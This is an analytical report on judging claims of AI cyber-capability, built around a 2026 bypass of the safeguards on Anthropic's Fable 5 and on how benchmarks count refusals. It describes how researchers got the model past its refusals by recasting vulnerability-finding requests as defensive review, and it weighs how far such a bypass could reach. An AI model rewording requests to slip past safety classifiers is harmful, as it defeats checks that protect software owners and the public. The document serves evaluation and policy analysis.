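# Counterfactual baselines in claims about AI cyber-capability: a new ability, or a difference in refusals?

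## What does it mean to say that an AI model has a new cyber capability?

The cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to do computer security work, especially finding weaknesses in software and turning them into attacks. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test for this ability because it can be used both to repair software and to break into it. When one model succeeds at a task and others fail, the successful model may have an ability the others lack, or the others may have refused the task. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need a counterfactual baseline, which is what a user could have achieved without that model by using other models, ordinary tools or human skill.

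The problem became a public dispute in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because of its hacking skills. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and had launched without a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts.

### Flaws, exploits and tests

*Vulnerabilities* (2022), a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, defines a vulnerability roughly as a weakness in software or hardware that, when exploited, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An exploit is the code or input that uses the weakness to make the software do what an attacker wants. NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, and security researchers also call the unknown flaw itself a zero-day. An N-day is a flaw that is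 public but still open on the many machines whose owners have not installed the fix.

A publicly known security flaw usually has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies its entry in a catalogue that the MITRE corporation has maintained since 1999. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, MITRE and a network of authorised organisations assign the numbers after someone reports a flaw, and a vendor can dispute an entry. The number lets people confirm they mean the same flaw, but it doesn't indicate how hard the flaw was to find or who else could have found it.

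Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Vulnerability discovery might mean reading a large body of code for lines that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploit development starts from a known flaw and looks for an input that crashes the program or makes it run an attacker's code. An attack needs both, and a model can be good at discovery and nearly useless at exploitation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also found memory flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger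 remotely, but it could not build a working remote exploit from any of them.

There are also stages between triggering a flaw and taking full control. A proof-of-concept shows that someone can reach a flaw, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, ExploitBench, that splits the path from trigger to full control into 16 separately checked steps. Every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside the browser engine's protected memory area. Because "the model exploited a bug" can describe anything from a crash to a takeover, readers need to know how far the model got.

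Two kinds of test recur in the evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* uses both. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. These tasks, even at expert level, test particular skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must combine many steps. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

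### Safeguards, and the versions of a model

A model may be able to do things that it doesn't do for users, because developers put two main barriers in the way. They can train the model to decline dangerous requests, which is called a trained refusal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines, treats this barrier as brittle, because such models will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Developers can also run a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests or outputs, regardless of what the main model would have done with them. The term "safeguards" covers both barriers, as well as monitoring and limits on access. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting an output that the safeguards are meant to block.

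An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The copy does not include the developer's classifiers, and its new owner can retrain it to stop refusing. This matters for the baseline because once an open-weight model can do a task, no company can withdraw that ability.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to the partners of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. On 9 June it launched two more products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, according to both Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

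When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 is therefore both Fable 5's stand-in and one of its natural comparators (models, tools or people given the same task so that an evaluator can judge the result). The other comparators that matter most here are GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's line of open-weight models.

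### Uplift, and over what

Uplift is the difference between what a user achieves with the model and what they would achieve under the counterfactual baseline. People choose different baselines, often without noticing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities, uses a past baseline. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. It gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons also requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. The cyber thresholds do not specify a year. A model reaches the "High" cyber level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

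The alternative is a moving baseline. In comments on the US draft guidelines, CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, defined marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that of already-released models and existing technology. Anthropic seems to have moved towards this kind of baseline within a month. Its launch post for Fable 5 described uplift as help towards serious harm that an attacker could not get from other sources, and gave internet search engines as the example. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores low for "capability gain" if widely available tools, explicitly including weaker AI models, can do the same.

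Almost any leading model of 2026 would give a hacker uplift compared with what was available in 2021, but the same model might give none compared with what was already on sale in June 2026. Both comparisons can be correct. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, helps show whether AI as a whole has changed the danger. A baseline that moves with the market helps show what anyone would gain by withholding one particular model. A dispute over whether Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous is about the moving baseline, even when the participants argue as if it were about the fixed one.

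### "Can", "better" and "only"

"Mythos has a new cyber capability" can mean that the model can do some task X, that it does X better than its predecessors, or that no other model can do X. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A single success is enough in principle to show that a model can do X, provided that someone verifies it and that the model did not remember the answer from its training data. Flaws in memory handling are easy to verify because standard tools detect them almost without error. When Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them turned out to be real. To avoid memorisation, Carlini and colleagues used zero-days, which nobody knew about and so cannot have been in the training data. But over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at publication, so outsiders could check very little. The team therefore published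 cryptographic fingerprints of its reports and promised to release the documents later.

The description of X also has to be no broader than the test supports. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute declined to extend the claim to well-defended systems.

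The claim that a model is "better than its predecessors" requires testing them all on the same tasks under the same conditions, with enough attempts to compare success rates. The institute's range also provides this comparison. Given the same budget of text to process, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. The test must also be hard enough that the best models don't all score near the maximum. If they do, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores can hide a large difference in ability.

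"Only this model can do X" is by far the hardest claim to establish, because it requires showing that nothing else available to a user can do X. The alternatives include rival companies' models, open-weight models and a cheaper model with a better scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and repeats its attempts), so the same company's earlier models are a poor sample. One counterexample disproves the claim. The closest thing to good evidence is a shared test that compares many models on equal terms. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in the browser engine for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did this even once with the standard scaffold, though one did it for 2 of the 41 with a proprietary scaffold. The results therefore support "only Mythos Preview" on that test with the standard scaffold, and "far more often than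 anything else tested" more generally.

Small changes in the definition of X can make the "only" claim true or false. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the initial request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. Exploiting this flaw is therefore not unique to Mythos Preview, but exploiting it unaided may be, though a comparison of two models is limited evidence. The claim may not stay true for long either, since Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

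### Three questions for any demonstration

When someone shows a model finding or exploiting a flaw, the significance of the result depends mostly on whether the model as sold refuses the task, whether its unrestricted version succeeds, and whether the alternatives succeed. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers.

| Model as sold refuses? | Unrestricted version succeeds? | Alternatives succeed? | What it means |
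|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A new ability behind safeguards; a bypass would release it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A difference in refusals; a bypass gives users what they can get elsewhere |
| Yes | No | Yes | The refusal hides a weakness, and the alternatives are ahead |
| Yes | No | No | The safeguards block something that no tested model can do |
| No | Yes | No | A new ability on open sale, with uplift for any customer |
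| No | Yes | Yes | A common ability, with little or no uplift |
| No | No | Yes | The model lags behind |
| No | No | No | The task is beyond every model tested so far |

Each row describes a task, not a whole model. Anthropic places the hardest exploit development in the top row because, by its account, Fable 5 blocks it, Mythos 5 does it, and no other model on the market comes close. A bypass led the US government to impose export controls on both models in June 2026. Anthropic places that bypass in the second row because it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so the blocked requests include both kinds of task.

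The table is hard to fill in accurately. An outside researcher with an ordinary subscription can test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and so has to rely on Anthropic, its partners or a government evaluator for the middle column. The refusal column is also easy to get wrong, because Fable 5 may hand a security question over to Opus 4.8, and the tester may then be grading Opus 4.8's answer. Anthropic switched this handover off for its own cyber tests, and Fable 5 then made no progress. That result measures the classifiers, and it would be a serious mistake to treat it as a measure of the model's ability. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) could lead readers to make it, although the article correctly describes a model with the tasks blocked. Whether a model "succeeds" is also a matter of degree. Most evaluators would count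 two exploits in several hundred attempts as a failure, but an attacker with money to spend might count them as a success.

Leaving the last column blank or filling it in wrongly leads to two errors. First, someone who sees a bypass produce a forbidden output may treat it as a new danger, assuming that a company would only block something special. Unless someone also tests the alternatives, the bypass shows only what the company chose to block. The second error is to treat a rival model's refusal as a lack of ability. An evaluator gives the rival the same task, it declines, and the score sheet records the refusal as if the model had tried and failed. In both cases, the refusal is evidence about safeguards and does not measure ability.

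## What did the Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US government treated a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that other commercially available models would have given the same answers without any bypass. Both sides were arguing over one research report by people at Amazon, so most of the dispute is about what that report tested and what anyone can infer from it.

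### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times beforehand and nobody had objected. That week, Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

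Other accounts make this look less accidental. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for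 everyone by about 10 p.m. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* calls this the first known use of export-control powers to remove AI software, rather than chips or hardware, from public access.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new safety classifier trained to catch the reported technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

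### What the Amazon researchers tested

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who received a copy of the report from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus for a security review of open-source code with known CVEs and of new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but complied when the researchers recast the request as ordinary defensive work. They still needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that such scripts could become proof-of-concept code, and that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

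That choice of material limits what the results can show. A known CVE has a public entry and often a public fix, so a model may remember it. (Anthropic's team had used zero-days to assess Mythos Preview for this reason.) Planted flaws avoid that problem, but how hard they are to find depends on the person who planted them. Neither kind is much use for showing that a model can do something unprecedented. According to Moussouris's description, though, Amazon's researchers were testing a safeguard, the model's refusal, and both kinds suit that purpose because the tester knows the right answers in advance and can score the output.

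They also gave the same code to Opus, which allows a rough comparison. Moussouris reports that Fable 5 refused the plain request, but not how Opus or Mythos responded to it. If Opus complied, the report that alarmed the government already contained evidence that an older, publicly available model would do the same work.

The public accounts differ a little on how far Fable 5 got. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the directive, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris's test scripts may well be the same thing under another name. A script that checks a repair generally triggers the flaw and tests whether the program still misbehaves, so on unrepaired code it also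 serves as a simple proof-of-concept. No public account reports that Fable 5 went on to gain control of a machine.

### Anthropic's reproduction

Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. It reported that many weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found, and gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as examples. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, and it named eight: its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

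Anthropic wrote that "many" models could find the flaws and that "every" model could exploit one of them. Exploitation is usually harder, so one would expect the reverse for a serious vulnerability. If Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, could write the demonstration, the flaw must have been easy to exploit once someone had pointed it out. Anthropic did not disclose whether any models failed to find the flaws, or which ones.

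In its 12 June statement, Anthropic also said that other publicly available models could discover the same vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass". If so, those models could find the flaws and would do so without refusing, and Fable 5 differed only in its refusals. But this claim was about finding flaws, and Anthropic did not repeat it on 30 June about the exploit demonstration. How Anthropic prompted the eight models for that demonstration is unknown.

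The answers in the Amazon report therefore added almost nothing for an attacker choosing tools on 12 June, who could have got them from a GPT-5.5 subscription or a copy of Kimi K2.7. The government restricted none of the comparison models, and because Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, no Commerce Department directive could have taken away an attacker's copy.

"Could" is imprecise here because Anthropic gave no success rates. It also didn't describe the set-up, and it matters a great deal whether the tester gives the model one short file or a whole codebase. A gap in reliability large enough to matter would be surprising for flaws this simple, but the published account does not rule it out.

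### The government's case, and Amazon's

Anthropic says the directive included no specific details of the national security concern, and the government appears to have published no technical assessment since. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasoning comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Accounts of the bypass differed. Axios' sources said that Amazon had managed to reach "portions" of the Mythos model that pose a threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* made a much stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris described something far more limited. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who gets an answer from Fable 5 has, in a trivial sense, reached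 "the Mythos model", but that doesn't mean they have unlocked its most dangerous abilities.

Axios reports that the five other companies telephoned officials, and Fox Business reports that they tested the model, but none of the accounts describes what they found. Anthropic understood on 12 June that one potential jailbreak had reached the government. Its reproduction covers only the Amazon report, so it has no bearing on any different and worse bypass that one of the five may have had.

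A better argument for the directive comes from an official who told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can match a few easy answers, because Fable 5 without its safeguards is Mythos 5, a more capable model than GPT-5.5. According to Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users the really dangerous capabilities were imminent. Running the same easy tasks on weaker models cannot refute that forecast, because it is about Fable 5's safeguards.

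But the forecast would follow from almost any breach, however small. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no AI model has those. A standard that no model can meet doesn't help anyone decide which bypasses are serious.

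The directive is also not good evidence of what officials thought this bypass could do, because they had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Financial Express relays a Semafor report that the government also suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it. There was also ill feeling over how Anthropic had responded to the problem. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness", while a source close to the company said that it had never refused to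 fix anything and had received no details.

Amazon has said very little. It did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model, and its spokesman said that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories. If that is right, Jassy, who raised the alarm, did not present the problem as unique to Fable 5. After the models returned, Amazon's cloud business wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that it was important to deal properly with problems that emerge after release, and referred readers to Anthropic's post.

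### The open letter's stronger claim

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Dozens of security professionals had signed by 15 June and nearly 150 by the next day, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "are not uniquely good" at it, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They added that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the behaviour described in the jailbreak reports.

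Anthropic agrees with the second of these claims and contradicts the first. In the same post in which it played down the bypass, Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Both positions led to "lift the controls", so it was easy to miss how different they are. If the signatories are right, even a complete bypass of Fable 5 would give attackers little that they lack. If Anthropic is right, a complete bypass would be a disaster, and the whole defence rests on this one having been minor. (The ExploitBench results, where Mythos Preview far outdid the other models, favour Anthropic, at least on exploit development.)

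The number of signatures adds less evidence than it seems to. According to Moussouris, who also signed, her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. People who use GPT-5.5 and Kimi on code every day are well placed to guess what those models would do with simple known flaws, but the 150 signers were predicting a result they hadn't reproduced.

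### How far could the same bypass reach?

Anthropic's reproduction shows whether these particular outputs gave anyone uplift, but not how much more the same technique would have gotten out of the model on harder targets.

Take two hypotheses. On the narrow one, the technique gets Fable 5 to do routine work that its classifiers block only as a precaution. On the broad one, it also gets Fable 5 to do work that no model except Mythos 5 can do. Let E be the evidence: with the bypass Fable 5 found some simple flaws, and weaker models found them too. Both hypotheses predict E almost equally well, because simple flaws are within everybody's reach whichever of them is true:

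P(E | narrow) ≈ P(E | broad)

The ratio of the two is therefore close to 1, so learning E should hardly change the odds between the hypotheses. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is probably accurate about what happened in the Amazon report, but it is easy to misread as a claim about everything the technique could have done.

Anthropic's description of its own safeguards is a reason to take the broad hypothesis seriously. In a follow-up post on what Fable 5's classifiers are for, Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk. It treats finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find as high-risk, and aims to block it. But the wording of a request does not reveal which kind of flaw the code contains. Haiku could carry out a request on one file, while only Mythos 5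 could carry out the identically worded request on another. A classifier can also look at the code, but to sort the two cases perfectly it would have to predict roughly what the larger model would find. A rewording that gets past the classifier when the flaws are easy to find might therefore also work when they are hard to find.

Other considerations favour the narrow hypothesis. The classifiers also examine the model's output, and a working chain of exploits looks dangerous however the request is worded. Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent a combined total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But a bypass could be far from universal and still unlock the one ability that matters.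 On balance, the technique probably would not have worked for much of exploit development, because the classifiers would have recognised the output as dangerous. It seems much less certain whether it would have worked for vulnerability discovery.

An experiment could settle whether the bypass unlocks abilities that other models lack. The evaluator would apply it to tasks that the unrestricted Mythos 5 can solve and other models cannot, and see whether Fable 5 now solves them. Such tasks exist for skills like exploit development, where Anthropic reports in its system card for the two models that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. The evaluator would need comparable tasks in vulnerability discovery, because the Amazon researchers mainly used the technique for that. A proper experiment would have five sets of runs on the same tasks, with equal budgets.

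| Model and request | What the runs establish |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, plain request | The task is within the underlying model's ability |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, plain request | The alternatives try and fail, as opposed to refusing |
| Fable 5, plain request | The safeguards do block the task |
| Fable 5, with the bypass | How much of the ability the bypass releases |
| Mythos 5, with the bypass wording | Whether the roundabout wording makes the model worse at the task |

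If the bypassed Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5, the government would have been right about the danger. If the classifiers intervened, or the score stayed at Opus 4.8's level, Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would hold up. The evaluator would have to log which model wrote each answer, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The last row is needed because an indirect request can get a worse answer than a direct one, so a low score for the bypassed Fable 5 might come from clumsy wording that an attacker would soon improve.

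Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. Anthropic may have run one privately during the two weeks it spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. If it did, it could release the score without describing the technique. Outsiders largely can't run a fair test now because, by Anthropic's figures, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. They would need the safeguards as they stood on 9 June, which only Anthropic can restore. In its system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that finding concerns updated safeguards, not the ones in place on 9 June.

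The missing test would also show whether the new classifier was worth having. Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that this has happened. If the technique could only reach work that GPT-5.5 does on request, the classifier hinders defenders for almost no gain in security. If the technique could have reached the discoveries that only Mythos 5 makes, the classifier closed a serious security gap.

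### Who ran the test, and who could check it

Anthropic chose the comparators, ran them and wrote up the result while the directive kept its best models off the market. Herrera and Nolan note that it had also filed to list its shares and that investors had just valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic therefore had a very strong interest in finding that other models could do the same thing.

The finding is still quite likely to be true, partly because it is unsurprising. Months earlier, Opus 4.6 had found more than a hundred real bugs in Firefox, so it is easy to believe that models of that class can spot simple flaws, some of them already in public catalogues. Amazon had its own report and the Commerce Department had spent two weeks examining the matter, so both could have objected, but neither seems to have disputed the reproduction in public. Their silence is weaker evidence than a second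 test would be, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to prolong the quarrel, and the government had just announced a settlement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public statement on that settlement described working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and did not mention whether other models could find the same flaws.

Moussouris comes closest to an outside check. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so she was criticising a body she advises. But Anthropic picked her, and she was campaigning against the controls. In her Luta Security post, written after the controls had ended, she stated that other frontier models would find the same bugs. This is an expert's judgement, not a report of tests she ran. Johnson is fair to write that the capabilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not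 cutting-edge, but those accounts are largely Anthropic's and should not be counted again as confirmation.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could in principle provide more independent evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's summary of their view. It also concerns the safeguards in general rather than the reproduction, and safeguards can be very strong overall but still have one bad gap.

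As of early October 2026, neither the Amazon report nor the prompts and trial counts behind Anthropic's reproduction seem to have been published. There is a good reason to keep the bypass private, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with other models. According to Anthropic, those models needed no bypass to find the flaws, and many of the flaws were already public. Anthropic or Amazon could publish the CVE numbers, the plain requests and the success rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anyone with access to those models could then check that part of the claim.

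## How can a refusal be told apart from an inability?

A benchmark usually records each task as solved or unsolved, so a model that declines a task gets the same zero as one that works on it for two hours and fails. The score combines two different quantities:

P(solved) = P(allowed) × P(solved | allowed)

P(allowed) is the chance that the model doesn't refuse a request and no safety classifier blocks it. P(solved | allowed) is the chance that the model succeeds at a request that is allowed. A raw score of 30% could mean that every request is allowed and the model solves 30% of them, or that a third are allowed and the model solves 90% of those. A developer can lower the score by tightening a classifier, without making the underlying model less able.

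Leaving refused tasks out of the calculation can increase the error they cause, because models don't refuse at random. Suppose two equally able models take a test of 100 tasks. When they try, each solves 70% of the 50 easy tasks and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Model A tries every task and scores 40%. Model B refuses every hard task and scores 35%. If the evaluator drops B's refusals, B has solved 35 tasks out of 50, and its score rises to 70%, far above the 40% it would score if it tried every task. Something like this probably happens in real tests, since building a working exploit is usually harder than spotting a flaw and also more likely to trigger a refusal.

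Someone who sees only B's results can't recover the 40%. B might have failed all 50 of the tasks it refused or solved all 50, so its true rate lies anywhere from 35% to 85%:

solved ÷ total ≤ true rate ≤ (solved + refused) ÷ total

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, and repeating the test doesn't narrow it if B keeps refusing the same tasks. A's 10% on the hard tasks is some evidence that B would do badly too, but that inference assumes the two models are equally able, which is what the evaluator was testing. The evaluator has to remove B's refusals and give it the same tasks again.

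Multiplying ability measured in one setting by the share of tasks not refused in another doesn't work either. For B, this would give 40% × 50% = 20%, but B scores 35%. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product, proficiency × (1 − refusal rate), as a "utility" score. Proficiency was measured on plainly artificial web servers, and refusals on the same pages presented as public websites. Nemotron Super 120B, an open model, got a utility of 2% because it mostly failed, though it refused almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 0% because it refused everything on the pages presented as public, even though it was proficient on the artificial servers when it tried. Refusal rates also differed between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in that comparison but none in a more realistic set of environments.

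### Refusals in published scores

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks, with three runs per task. It counted refusals as failures but also reported how many there were. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. By the formula above, its true success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the paper rightly attributes the zero to a policy filter.

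Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, also scored zero, but it tried and failed. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it ran code of its own choosing for none of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block exploit development. Its score is therefore evidence of inability, at least with the scaffold and budget used.

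Kassianik and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models twice, before and after their account passed the first level of OpenAI's identity verification in July 2026. The "refusals dropped" and "possible range" columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Raw score | Refusals out of 117 | Score with refusals dropped | Possible range | Raw score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
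| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% | 9.4–100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 98.7% | 65.8–99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 86.9% | 79.5–88.0% | 72.6% |

Judging by raw scores, Sol looks by far the weakest of the three before verification, but it is the strongest afterwards. Excluding refusals from the scores would have made Sol and Terra look more capable than they are, much as it does for the invented model B.

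Kassianik and colleagues stress that the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the date and OpenAI's own systems may have changed along with the account's status. Luna's later score falls below the bottom of its possible range, so something besides refusals must have differed, even if it was only luck. But an incapable model wouldn't solve 87% of the tasks by luck, so Sol's original 9.4% clearly did not measure its ability.

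The refusal counts depend on how the software recognises a refusal. Kassianik and colleagues' detector looks for a content filter's signal, or for a message that calls no tool and contains an apology, a policy statement or an expression of inability. A model that tries to solve a puzzle and then writes that it can't could therefore be counted as refusing. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures on Cybench are labelled refusals, which may be correct, but confirming that would require reading the transcripts. Fable 5's refusals are not in doubt, because it never used a tool and so hadn't attempted the puzzles.

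### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators can remove refusals in several ways, but none removes every refusal. The most common is to switch off the classifiers that act as filters. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 real, known vulnerabilities to turn into working exploits, under OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that lift the filters for approved security research. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks. When the team turned OpenAI's default filters back on, they blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used a tool. GPT-5.5 can therefore score 120 or zero on the same kind of task depending on whether the filters are on, and a results table could easily omit that setting.

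Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Wang and colleagues still saw 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, so without refusals it would have solved between 54 and 90, still fewer than GPT-5.5's 120. Refusals therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.5, though they leave uncertain how many tasks it could have solved.

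Some runs don't clearly fit either category. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Giving up too soon may be poor judgement, which is a kind of inability, or a trained reluctance that appears as pessimism. It's hard to see how an outsider could tell which from the transcript alone.

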